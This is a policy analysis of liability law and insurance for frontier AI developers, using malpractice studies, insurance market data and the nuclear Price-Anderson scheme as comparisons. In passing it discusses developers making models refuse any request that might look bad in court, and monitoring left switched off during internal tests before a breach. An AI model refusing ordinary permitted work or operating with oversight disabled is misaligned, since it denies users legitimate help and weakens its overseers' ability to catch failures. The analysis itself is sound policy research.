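| $100bn, $200m | $10bn | $50m (declines) | $900m | $100m (declines) | $900m |
| $100bn, $200m | $130bn | $500m (accepts) | 0 | $1bn (accepts) | $500m |
| $1tn, $1bn | $130bn | $650m (declines) | $8.7bn | $1.3bn (accepts) | $5bn |

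The amounts in the last four columns are yearly averages. In the second row, the company takes the same care under both rules, but victims do better under strict liability because the company compensates them. In the third row, victims do better under negligence, even though a careful company pays them nothing, because the disaster is half as likely.

Negligence liability depends on a court being able to tell that the company skipped the precaution, a weakness the table does not show. In the third case, if victims had less than about a 77 per cent chance of proving this, the company would again save money by skipping the precaution. That level of proof is hard to reach when experts disagree about what good AI safety practice is.

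The other weakness of negligence is that courts usually ask how carefully a company carried out an activity, and seldom whether it should have done so at all. Suppose a model would earn its developer $300 million a year after the cost of care, but would still cause an expected $500 million a year in harm to strangers. Under a negligence rule, a developer that met the standard of care would release the model. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay for the harm would not release it.

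SB 3444 would have weakened both rules. For harms above $1 billion, a developer would not have owed damages for omitting a precaution that its own protocol didn't mention, unless the omission was reckless. If the protocol did mention the precaution, the developer could have lost its exemption by skipping it before release. The bill would thus have encouraged developers to keep their promises but also to promise little. It would also have removed liability for disasters where the harm is between $1 billion and the most a company can pay, the range in which damages would otherwise give the strongest reason for care. American law also limits what reactor operators owe after a nuclear accident, but it requires them to fund compensation in return, and SB 3444 included no such requirement for AI developers.

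Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof by holding too few assets to pay damages. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. A tiny firm can't afford to train a frontier model, but a large developer could put a risky product in a thinly funded subsidiary. The usual remedy is a law requiring companies to hold insurance or reserves.

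### What happened when the law changed for doctors

These calculations assume that companies respond to financial incentives as the formulas predict. To test that, researchers look for natural experiments, in which the law changes for some people while their work stays the same. Medicine has many, because American states have at different times capped the damages patients can win from doctors.

The usual method compares the change in a state that adopted a cap with the change in states that didn't. Suppose injuries rise from 20 to 26 per thousand patients in a state with a new cap, and from 20 to 24 in states without one. The estimated effect of the cap is:

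(26 − 20) − (24 − 20) = 2 injuries per thousand patients

Looking only at the first state would have suggested an effect of six. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effect of anything that changed all states equally, such as a new way of recording injuries. This method, called difference-in-differences, fails if the states' trends would have diverged even without the cap. Researchers therefore check whether the trends were parallel before the cap, although that can't prove they would have stayed parallel.

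Kessler and McClellan (1996) used this approach in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* to study elderly heart patients treated in 1984, 1987 and 1990. In states that had adopted laws directly reducing doctors' liability, such as caps on damages, hospital spending fell by 5 to 9 per cent, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. This suggested that doctors had been ordering treatment to protect themselves from lawsuits and that patients did about as well without it.

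Later work has cast doubt on this. In *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine, Revisited* (2017), Paik, Black and Hyman examined nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. They found no significant change in Medicare's hospital spending, while spending in its other main category, which includes doctors' services, rose by roughly 4 per cent. They also found no fall in spending after the caps of the 1980s.

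For AI safety, the effect on patients matters more than the effect on spending. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2006. Preventable injuries in hospital, such as infections and objects left inside patients after surgery, gradually rose in those states relative to states that had not adopted caps. A gradual rise would be expected if hospitals slowly stopped investing in safety, but it also leaves more time for something unrelated to affect the five states.

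In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found no such decline after caps. But when some states stopped judging doctors by local custom and switched to national standards, quality appeared to rise where the new standard demanded more. So what the law requires of doctors may matter more than how much they pay for falling short.

The evidence from births is more complicated. Using American birth records from 1989 to 2001, Currie and MacLeod (2008) found in *First Do No Harm?* that caps on damages for pain and suffering increased both caesarean sections and complications of labour. But complications fell when some states stopped making one defendant pay the whole award if others couldn't. Under the old rule, a doctor could count on a richer hospital to cover part of her share. Without that backstop, she had more to lose and seems to have taken more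 care.

### Patients who could not sue

Caps on damages remove only part of the threat of a lawsuit. The threat is closer to absent at American military hospitals, because active-duty service members can't sue over careless treatment there.

| Patient | At a military hospital | At a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Service member on active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Member of the family | Can sue | Can sue |

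In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared soldiers with their relatives. The two groups differ in age and health, so a simple comparison inside military hospitals would have been misleading. But when the government closed a military hospital, both groups had to go elsewhere more often, and only the soldiers gained the right to sue. If soldiers' treatment changed more than their relatives' did, the right to sue was a likely reason.

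They estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. They called the evidence suggestive. In *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (2020), the same economists found that immunity led to more caesareans and more intensive treatment during childbirth, again without measurable harm. Fear of lawsuits seems to make doctors provide more of some kinds of care and less of others, which is one reason total spending is a poor measure of care.

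The lack of measurable harm to the soldiers is the best evidence against Bessent's view, because they had no right to sue at all. But even when relatives sue, doctors in military hospitals don't usually pay damages themselves, since the government is the defendant. A successful claim can still damage a doctor's record. The study shows what happens when doctors no longer face that risk, and the effect may be quite different when a company no longer risks billions of its own dollars.

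### From doctors to AI developers

Together these studies give good evidence that the law affects how doctors work, and much weaker evidence that it makes patients safer. Damages would probably matter more to AI developers than to doctors. Most doctors have insurance that pays nearly all of an award, and their premiums often depend more on specialty and location than on their own record. A developer that can't buy enough cover would have to pay the rest itself. Doctors also have other reasons to be careful, because they meet the people they might hurt and can lose their licences. A developer may never meet its victims and needs no licence to train a model.

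Other differences, however, could make liability a weaker deterrent for AI developers than for hospitals. Malpractice is common enough that doctors know what a careless act looks like and hospitals see claims every year, whereas a developer may never have experienced the disaster it is supposed to prevent. If its managers underestimate the chance of that disaster or expect to have left by the time it happens, even unlimited liability would change little.

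A natural experiment on AI disasters themselves is not feasible. To distinguish a 1 per cent yearly risk from a 0.5 per cent one by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 4,700 company-years of records under each law. The nine companies in the AI Safety Index would take more than 500 years to accumulate that many company-years.

Researchers could instead measure care, such as how long a company tests a model or how quickly it fixes known flaws. They would still need developers unaffected by the law to compare against. The Illinois exemption would have been hard to study because the large developers sell in every state and generally offer the same models everywhere. The EU directive may be more useful because it covers harm to individuals but not to business property. Researchers could see whether companies improve their consumer products more than their business products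 after December 2026. If both kinds of product use the same model, safeguards built into it would improve both and make the effect look smaller than it is.

Medicine also shows the risk of measuring care by effort alone. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a test that helps her in court more than it helps the patient. Developers could similarly make models refuse any request that might look bad in a trial. Refusals also cause problems, as Hugging Face found during its investigation.

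### Objections to relying on liability

Victims may be unable to prove that a model caused their loss, because an attacker could have used several models or found the same information elsewhere. In the $100 billion example, the large company takes the precaution under strict liability only if victims have at least a 40 per cent chance of proving their case. At 25 per cent, the company declines because the precaution would cost $200 million and save it only $125 million.

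Economists' answer to this is to multiply the damages. If only one case in four succeeds, a court could award four times the harm, so that the company pays the right amount on average. But four times $100 billion is far more than the company's $130 billion. Even with the multiplier, the company saves only about $163 million and still declines. Making causation easier to prove, as the EU directive does, works better here because it raises the chance of payment without requiring money the company doesn't have. Developers can also keep records of what their agents do, and the Hugging Face investigation shows that such records can identify those responsible. Some scholars would also let courts award extra damages for near-catastrophes, while the company can still pay.

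Courts are slow, and AI changes quickly. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, $500 million due in ten years is worth about $193 million today, less than the $200 million cost of the precaution. Courts can add interest to make up for the delay, and a company's investors and insurers may react long before a judgment, but neither helps if the company goes bankrupt in the meantime. A regulator or an auditor can act before anyone is hurt, so the delay is a strong reason to have safety rules as well as liability, but it is no reason to exempt developers from paying.

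The threat of lawsuits may also make companies more secretive. If an engineer writes down a concern, a victim's lawyer can later use it as evidence, so managers may prefer that she not write it down. The RISE Act is meant to solve this by offering immunity in exchange for disclosure. But lawsuits can also force a company to reveal documents it would rather hide, and a law can require disclosure without offering immunity, as Illinois did with SB 315.

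American aviation law has a narrower solution than exempting companies from liability. It keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue the airline and prove their case with other evidence. A similar rule for AI incidents would let companies tell investigators what went wrong without giving plaintiffs an admission to use in court, and the companies would remain just as liable for the harm.

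## What insurance OpenAI and Anthropic can buy

Courts and legislatures decide how much a developer owes after an accident, and insurers decide how much of that they will cover. So far they have offered the leading developers very little. The best-known figure for OpenAI's coverage is at most $300 million, while one copyright case cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had standard wording for excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers may charge a high price or refuse coverage largely because of what they don't know, so neither is necessarily an expert verdict on a company's safety.

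### Cover and bills so far

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon. According to Dey's summary of the report for Reuters, another source put the figure significantly lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might lose in court. Reuters could not verify the report, so $300 million is best treated as a high estimate for that time.

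OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI had roughly $60 billion from investors to draw on. A captive sets money aside for future claims, which may help victims if the rest of the company runs out of cash. But unless the captive buys cover from other insurers, every dollar it pays still comes from OpenAI. It then works like a reserve, and OpenAI keeps its financial incentive to be careful.

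In September 2025, a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors who had sued it over pirated copies of their books. Dey reports that Anthropic was using some of its own funds, and Sellers (2026) confirms in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not pay the whole sum. The case shows that a leading developer had little insurance cover for a large loss. It is weak evidence about safety, because the dispute was over how Anthropic obtained its training data, not over anything its models did.

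Other figures suggest that no developer could have bought enough coverage. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, says the reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

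| Item | Amount | Share of Anthropic's settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's highest limit for model errors | $50m | 3% |
| OpenAI's reported cover, 2025 | up to $300m | up to 20% |
| Loss at one company that insurers could absorb, according to Kalinich | $400–500m | 27–33% |
| Anthropic's settlement | $1.5bn | 100% |

The shortage doesn't seem to come from a lack of buyers. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Lewin-Smith gains from talk of unmet demand, but the head of the insurance brokerage at Marsh, the world's largest broker, also says there is too little capacity for every kind of risk the AI boom is creating.

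### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic describes the same problem in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for its share offering. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm. National Law Review quotes a second warning, that Anthropic may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, and could face large uninsured losses.

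Companies list many risks in such filings, partly because shareholders can sue if a company leaves out a danger it knew about. The warning is therefore not a forecast, and it includes no estimate of how large or likely the harm is. But it is consistent with what insurers and brokers say, and Anthropic has little to gain from telling investors that it is underinsured.

Sellers also found disclosures that directors' and officers' insurance, which protects executives from personal liability, is getting more expensive, and that Anthropic has given some indemnities without a cap. An indemnity is a promise to repay someone else's losses, such as the cost to a customer of a lawsuit over something the model produced. These indemnities make Anthropic an external backstop for its customers, and the amount it owes can grow with their losses. But software contracts often cap what the developer owes.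 *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute, points out that developers' caps leave the businesses that use AI, and ultimately consumers, to cover the rest.

### Why insurers hold back

To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often losses happen and how large they get. Generative AI is too new to have a long record of losses. Lawsuits over it in the United States grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo's data in the CSIS paper, so even a good record from 2023 would be little help in predicting losses in 2027. The paper applies an established list of nine tests of whether a risk is insurable and finds that generative AI clearly fails three: insurers can't bound the largest loss, estimate how often losses will occur, or see what the policyholder is doing. CSIS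 considers the last failure the most basic. An insurer often can't find out which models a business runs, what it uses them for, or whether the controls it describes exist.

A federal database of AI incidents, which CSIS recommends, would help insurers estimate the risk of common losses, such as losses from false statements by chatbots. It would help much less with disasters, because insurers would see near misses like the Hugging Face breach but would still have to guess how often a near miss turns into a disaster.

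Many claims from one model are harder for an insurer to deal with than missing data. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total would exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years, so a modest reserve is enough. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a fault that causes a $10 million claim from every one of them. The insurer would still pay an average of $100 million a year, but it would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owe $10 billion in the other.

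Selling more policies makes the second case worse, because each new customer adds to the same possible loss. In remarks that aicentral recounts, Kalinich said insurers can handle a large loss at one company, but not one model failing everywhere at once. A single fault is unlikely to hurt every customer equally, since some will notice it sooner or use the model for less important work. But a fault that hurt one customer in ten would still produce $1 billion in claims.

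Policy wording adds to the uncertainty. Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of the AI risks that insurers cover are "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes them. An insurer may learn that it has covered a chatbot only after a claim. New policies written for AI also have gaps. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes some that cover only a listed model used for a stated purpose, and others that exclude systems the policyholder can't explain. Those exclusions might apply to every frontier model, because developers can't fully explain how their models reach an answer.

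### The exclusions of 2026

Verisk, whose standard forms most American commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against ordinary claims by outsiders, such as for injury, property damage or defamation.

| Form | What it removes when the loss arises out of generative AI |
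|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Losses under separate policies for products and completed work |

According to National Law Review, the phrase "arising out of" means that AI need not be the only cause of a loss for the exclusion to apply, and a court may have to decide how close the connection must be. If a technician floods a basement by following a chatbot's instructions, the insurer could try to invoke the exclusion. The insurer Berkley has gone further than Verisk with an "absolute" exclusion for some specialist policies, which applies to the actual or alleged use of any AI. Because ordinary office software now includes AI, an insurer with this exclusion might find a reason to contest almost any claim.

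Counts of these exclusions overstate how widespread they are. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80 per cent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in filings across 49 states by the middle of the year. That is about 48 per state, so the total probably counts many insurers once for each state. An insurer that files an exclusion also doesn't have to use it. AIG told a regulator it had no plans to use the exclusions for now, and Bloomberg Law describes their rollout so far as limited.

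Marsh nevertheless objected to the exclusions in October 2026. In a letter to leading insurers, its head of insurance broking, Nick Studer, called them a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists on the exclusions. It accepts, however, that AI agents create some new risks that insurers, brokers and clients must work out together.

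Marsh acts for the companies that buy insurance and earns money when they buy it, so it was likely to take their side. Its argument is strongest against broad exclusions, because businesses can't easily separate AI from the rest of their work. It is a weaker defence of the old policies, which also lead to disputes because nobody wrote them with AI in mind. A narrow exclusion paired with a separate AI policy might make it clearer to both sides who pays. Cyber insurance developed in roughly this way, but CSIS says that market took about 20 years to mature.

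### What an insurer can find out

An insurer that offers cover may learn things about a company that the public can't. It usually starts by asking questions, and underwriters at Beazley, a London insurer, now ask about AI governance before they agree to cover a business. A company has a reason to answer truthfully, because an insurer that discovers a false answer may refuse to pay. But someone at head office can honestly describe a monitoring system without knowing that engineers have left it off for one set of tests, as they did before the Hugging Face breach.

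Tests provide better evidence. Insurers often price AI policies by running the system in simulations and counting its errors, which the Journal compares to an audit. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance. An insurer can check how well that tool does its one job by using past loans, but a frontier model has many uses, and its most dangerous behaviour may appear only when thousands of copies work together for days.

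The insurer can also set conditions. QBE, an Australian insurer, covers fines under the EU's AI law only if the policyholder can show that it follows the law's governance rules. A similar condition could require a developer to keep monitoring on during internal tests, which would have addressed a known weakness at OpenAI. Anyone trying to distinguish the developer's own practices from those the insurer required would then need the answers the developer gave before the insurer set its terms.

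David Sacks, who is now on a White House AI task force, has suggested that directors' and officers' insurance could help enforce the voluntary agreement on internal controls that AI companies signed in September 2026. If staff report a safety problem under the agreement and executives ignore it, an insurer might sometimes refuse to cover those executives. That would give executives a personal reason to act on warnings, but it might also give them a reason to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing, as the threat of lawsuits can.

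Outsiders rarely see this information. An insurer has no duty to publish a developer's answers or test results, and the developer probably wouldn't buy the policy if the insurer published them. Disclosing the policy's price would be easier, though outsiders would find it harder to interpret.

### What a premium measures

A premium has at least three parts. Let p be the yearly chance of a claim, R the amount the insurer would then pay, a its administrative cost, K the capital it holds in case the claim comes, and k the yearly return that investors want on that capital. Then:

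Premium = pR + a + kK

The first part of the premium covers the expected loss, and the second pays for brokers, testing and paperwork. The third is a charge for uncertainty, because an insurer needs more capital if it doesn't trust its estimate of p or fears that many customers will claim at once.

A hypothetical insurer sells three policies, one to a warehouse owner and one to each of two AI developers. Each policy pays $50 million after a serious accident. Investors want a 10 per cent return on the capital the insurer holds. The warehouse has decades of records and its fires are unrelated to fires elsewhere, so the insurer holds only $5 million for that policy, compared with $40 million for each AI developer.

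| | Warehouse | Careful AI developer | Careless AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a claim | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Expected loss | $1.5m | $0.5m | $1.0m |
| Administrative cost | $0.2m | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Charge for uncertainty | $0.5m | $4.0m | $4.0m |
| Premium | $2.2m | $5.0m | $5.5m |

The careful developer is only a third as likely as the warehouse to have an accident, but it pays more than twice as much for insurance. Dividing the careful developer's premium by the $50 million payout would suggest a risk of 10 per cent, ten times the insurer's own estimate. The careless developer is twice as risky as the careful one but pays only 10 per cent more, a difference of $500,000 that would not worry either company's managers much.

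Better data would make the price more informative about how careful a developer is. If good records and independent testing let the insurer reduce its capital from $40 million to $10 million, the careful developer would pay $2 million and the careless one $2.5 million. The gap would still be $500,000, but it would now be 25 per cent of the careful developer's premium.

An insurer can also refuse to cover a developer because it has already insured other companies against failures of the developer's model. Suppose an insurer will risk no more than $200 million on the failure of any one model, and has already sold four $50 million policies to banks that use the developer's model. It would turn the developer down even if the developer had the best safeguards in the industry.

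Cheap insurance can also make a developer look safer than it is. Suppose the true chance of a claim is 2 per cent, and three insurers estimate it at 1, 2 and 3 per cent. The developer will buy from the first, so the price will reflect the most optimistic estimate. An insurer that wants to win customers early may charge even less. A policy may also be cheap because it excludes the disasters that matter most.

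Comparisons work better when the same insurer offers two developers the same cover at the same time. The administrative cost and the charge for uncertainty cancel out if they are equal, as they are in the table. Dividing the $500,000 difference in premiums by the $50 million payout then gives the one percentage point of extra risk. If the insurer published its estimates of p, this calculation would be unnecessary, though the estimates could still be wrong.

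### When insurers make companies safer

According to Trout, whether insurance makes a company safer depends on the risk, the policyholder, the insurer and the market. Some of the best evidence he cites comes from studies of pollution. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower studied a Texas insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas companies to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Small producers then did substantially less environmental harm, but also produced less. Most large producers were unaffected. This fits the theory that insurance premiums have less effect on a company that can already pay for its accidents. It suggests that compulsory insurance would change a well-funded AI developer's behaviour mainly for harms larger than its own assets, which insurers are least willing to cover.

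Insurers have also improved safety for whole industries. In 1896, according to CSIS, fire insurers founded the American association that still writes model fire codes. States and cities usually adopt the codes because insurers grade how well each community enforces them. Car insurers have had a research institute since 1959, and Trout cites a study linking its headlight ratings to nighttime crash rates. The link alone doesn't prove that the ratings made roads safer, since careful drivers may choose cars with better headlights. Trout also warns that such cooperation between rival insurers is unusual.

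The federal terrorism insurance programme is a counterexample. It covers part of insurers' losses after a large attack and charges them flat rates, which it collects only afterwards. Trout reports evidence that this led insurers to take less care than insurers in other rich countries with similar programmes. The programme still achieved its aim of getting more businesses to buy private cover, so a programme can succeed at compensating victims while weakening the reasons to prevent losses.

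Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI, and its record is disputed. CSIS claims that insurers' demands determined how companies practiced cybersecurity. The same paper says that the market never developed the means to verify security, so insurers priced risk without getting companies to reduce it. Both claims can be partly true, because insurers can use a questionnaire to get thousands of companies to buy the same protections without finding out whether anyone uses them properly.

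Insurers may have made it harder to learn from attacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, describes how lawyers managing a breach response often discourage investigators from writing down their findings, because victims might use a report in court. Cyber insurers commonly help choose and pay those lawyers. An insurer facing a large claim might well have advised OpenAI not to publish its technical report on the Hugging Face breach.

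The size of the policy limits both the good and bad effects of insurance. If a developer has $300 million of cover and faces a $10 billion loss, it would still bear 97 per cent of the loss, provided it could pay, so the policy can't cause much moral hazard. But the insurer has little to gain from making the developer safer. If the chance of a claim is 1 per cent a year, the insurer expects to pay $3 million a year, and halving that chance would save it only $1.5 million a year. That might pay for a few specialists, but not for serious supervision of a company that spends billions on training models.

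Under a negligence rule, an insurer has little reason to reward a developer for exceeding the legal standard of care. Trout thinks insurers are more useful under strict liability.

### The case for a specialised AI insurer

Trout doesn't expect the market to produce effective supervision by itself. He proposes that the law require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, but not everyday losses. Ideally they would all use one specialised insurer, owned by the developers it covers. It could concentrate expertise, fund safety research that helps all its members, and avoid cutting prices to compete with a rival. Under his proposal, a developer could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer that it alone owned, because no outsider would then have money at stake. OpenAI was reportedly considering a captive.

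An insurer owned jointly by AI developers would not care which of them won the most customers. It could also see how careful each developer was, which would help with promises like Anthropic's, where the duty to delay a model depends on competitors' safeguards. But the developers might vote for lenient inspections, and a mistake by the insurer would affect all of them.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, is trying to build part of this system without a new law. One of its founders, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic, and the company has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. It combines insurance with a certification standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, under which auditors check things like security, safety and reliability. Combining the two is attractive because an insurer may have to pay for an accident if the certificate is wrong, whereas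 an ordinary auditor still gets its fee.

The company has a commercial interest in this argument, because a compulsory insurance law would probably bring business to specialists like it. Kvist told the Journal that the planned share offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI were drawing attention to gaps in insurance. The standard is also aimed at agents that businesses use, so an agent that answers customers' questions can pass without anyone examining how the developer of the underlying model guards that model against theft or tests it before release.

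Critics doubt that insurers will be strict even when their own money is at stake. Abraham and Schwarcz made the general case in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) applied the lessons of cyber insurance to AI. An insurer can protect itself against a bad risk by charging more, lowering the coverage limit or adding an exclusion, all of which cost less than making the policyholder safer. A new insurer may also prefer to certify many customers quickly, even though it won't know the cost of the resulting claims until years later. The most convincing evidence against the critics would be claims records showing that certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified agents.

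## Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act: a liability cap with shared cover

For decades, American nuclear power has had much of what Trout wants for AI. Reactor operators must buy insurance, they jointly own one of their insurers, and they inspect one another's plants. They also pay for one another's accidents, up to a limit that dates back to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The system would cover all of the victims' losses in a $10 billion accident, but only about a third of them in a $50 billion one. It is much harder to tell how much the system has made reactors safer, which matters to anyone who wants to copy it for AI.

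### Who pays after a reactor accident

The act makes the company that operates a reactor liable for all nuclear damage to the public. Victims don't have to work out whether the fault lay with the operator, the reactor's designer or a supplier of valves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), operators must also waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, which comes close to strict liability. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so victims depend on the money that the act provides. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts:

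1. Each site carries $500 million of liability insurance, the most that private insurers offer. They sell it through a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, for an average of about $1.1 million a year at a site with one reactor.
2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, operators share the excess equally among all large reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor. The scheme covers 95 reactors, so this layer is worth about $15 billion. Operators pay nothing into it until an accident happens.
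3. If a court finds that claims may exceed the first two layers, operators owe a surcharge of up to 5 per cent, or $7.9 million per reactor. This brings the total to about $16.3 billion, the cap on what the industry owes.
4. Above the cap, Congress decides whether to provide more. The act doesn't say where that money would come from.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, each operator must prove every year that it could pay its share, for example with a letter of credit or with accounts showing that it could raise the money within three months. If an operator doesn't pay, the commission can pay instead, take a claim on the operator's property and eventually end its licence. An operator has to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year for any one accident, which protects companies that did nothing wrong from sudden ruin.

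| Source of money | $10bn accident | $50bn accident |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own insurance | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Shared payments by all operators | $9.5bn | $15.0bn |
| Surcharge | 0 | $0.75bn |
| Left to Congress or the victims | 0 | $33.7bn |

After the $10 billion accident, operators would owe $100 million per reactor, paid in instalments into a fifth year. A company whose only reactor caused the accident would pay the same $100 million, or 1 per cent of the damage. After the $50 billion accident, it would pay $166 million, or a third of 1 per cent.

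Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, objects that the shared layer is worth less than its face value because operators pay it over roughly six years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the full $158 million is worth about $139 million on the day of the first payment. The layer also shrinks as reactors close, and a bad accident could speed up closures. Japan shut down all its reactors within two years of the 2011 Fukushima disaster. An operator with an idle reactor would find it harder to pay its share, so the scheme has a milder form of the problem with Broadcom, whose fortunes are tied to Anthropic's.

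The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that Fukushima caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It calculates that liability for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion. No American accident has come close to these sums. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and the families returned several thousand dollars they hadn't used, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

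### Who prevents the accidents

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the greatest formal power over safety, because nobody can run a commercial reactor without its licence. Insurers also inspect plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how engineers from American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, visit plants regularly and give operators their reports and recommendations. The pool is the only seller of the compulsory cover, so it can't lose an operator to a more lenient insurer.

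A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers damage to the plants themselves. NEIL is a mutual, owned by its policyholders. After Three Mile Island, the commission feared that an operator might not be able to afford the cleanup of its own reactor, so it began to require on-site property insurance. Operators must now carry at least $1.06 billion of this insurance per site, and only NEIL currently sells it.

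NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in 1979 after the accident. INPO inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. Because the commission requires the insurance and only NEIL sells it, an operator that refused INPO's inspectors would have trouble keeping its licence.

INPO can also embarrass managers. Trout recounts a case from *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's history of the institute, in which a company ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the company's board and the commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

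### Why competitors inspect one another

Shared payments give every operator a reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country. If better inspections halved one reactor's yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, expected harm would fall by $5 million a year. Insurers would save $250,000 of that, and operators would save the remaining $4.75 million, or $50,000 for each of the 95 reactors.

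If the inspections cost $1 million a year, an operator with one reactor would not pay for them alone, because it would save only $50,000. If all the operators split the bill, each pays about $10,500 per reactor to save $50,000. Shared liability gives the industry a reason to monitor its members, but the industry needs a body like INPO to do the monitoring and collect the money.

The arrangement also weakens the careless operator's incentive to prevent accidents. If it had to pay for the whole accident, the improvement would save it $5 million a year in expected damages. Under the act, the operator saves $50,000, and other operators get most of the rest of the savings. An operator still has a great deal to lose, because an accident can destroy its reactor. Anthony Heyes, an economist writing in the magazine Regulation (2002), expected damage to the plant and the company's reputation to be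 enormously expensive, though far less than the $100 billion of harm a worst-case accident could do.

The dates suggest that shared liability was not the main reason operators created INPO. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) report in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* that total liability for an accident was limited to $560 million until 1982, and reached $7 billion only with amendments in 1988. So when operators created INPO in 1979, they had fairly little to lose from one another's damages, and far more to lose if the public turned against nuclear power or the regulator closed their plants. Trout himself lists fragile public trust, peer pressure and the constant threat of regulation among the reasons the industry managed to regulate itself.

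### Can insurance take credit for safer reactors?

Rees, in a subtitle, calls what happened after 1979 a "transformation of nuclear safety". Trout cites commentators who found INPO very effective, but doesn't estimate how many accidents INPO or the insurers prevented.

Such an estimate would be hard to make. Only some states capped malpractice damages, but after Three Mile Island the commission's new requirements, INPO and NEIL's membership rule applied to reactors nationwide, leaving no comparable American reactors without them. Foreign reactors are a poor comparison group because their owners and regulators also knew about the accident.

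The accident record is also less informative than it looks. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without an accident that exhausted the first layer of insurance. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that is compatible with a rate as high as one such accident per 1,500 reactor-years, or about one every 16 years across 95 reactors. The true rate may be far lower, but the record can't show that, let alone how much insurance has contributed to safety.

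Researchers could instead study whether smaller events, such as emergency shutdowns, became rarer after an insurer's visit. But inspectors tend to concentrate on plants that have just had a bad year, and some of those would have improved without a visit.

Insurance probably deserves some credit, because NEIL makes it hard for an operator to refuse INPO's inspections. But NEIL gets much of that power from the commission, which requires operators to buy the cover. Operators also take INPO's warnings more seriously because the commission can act on them. Removing any one of the three would have weakened the others, so their contributions can't be separated cleanly.

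### What the cap is worth to operators

Critics of the act call the cap a subsidy, because without it operators would have to pay for larger accidents or insure against them. To value it, economists need the expected damage above the cap. Let D be the damage that a reactor causes in a year, C the cap and M the largest possible damage. Then:

Expected damage above the cap = ∫ P(D > x) dx, from x = C to x = M

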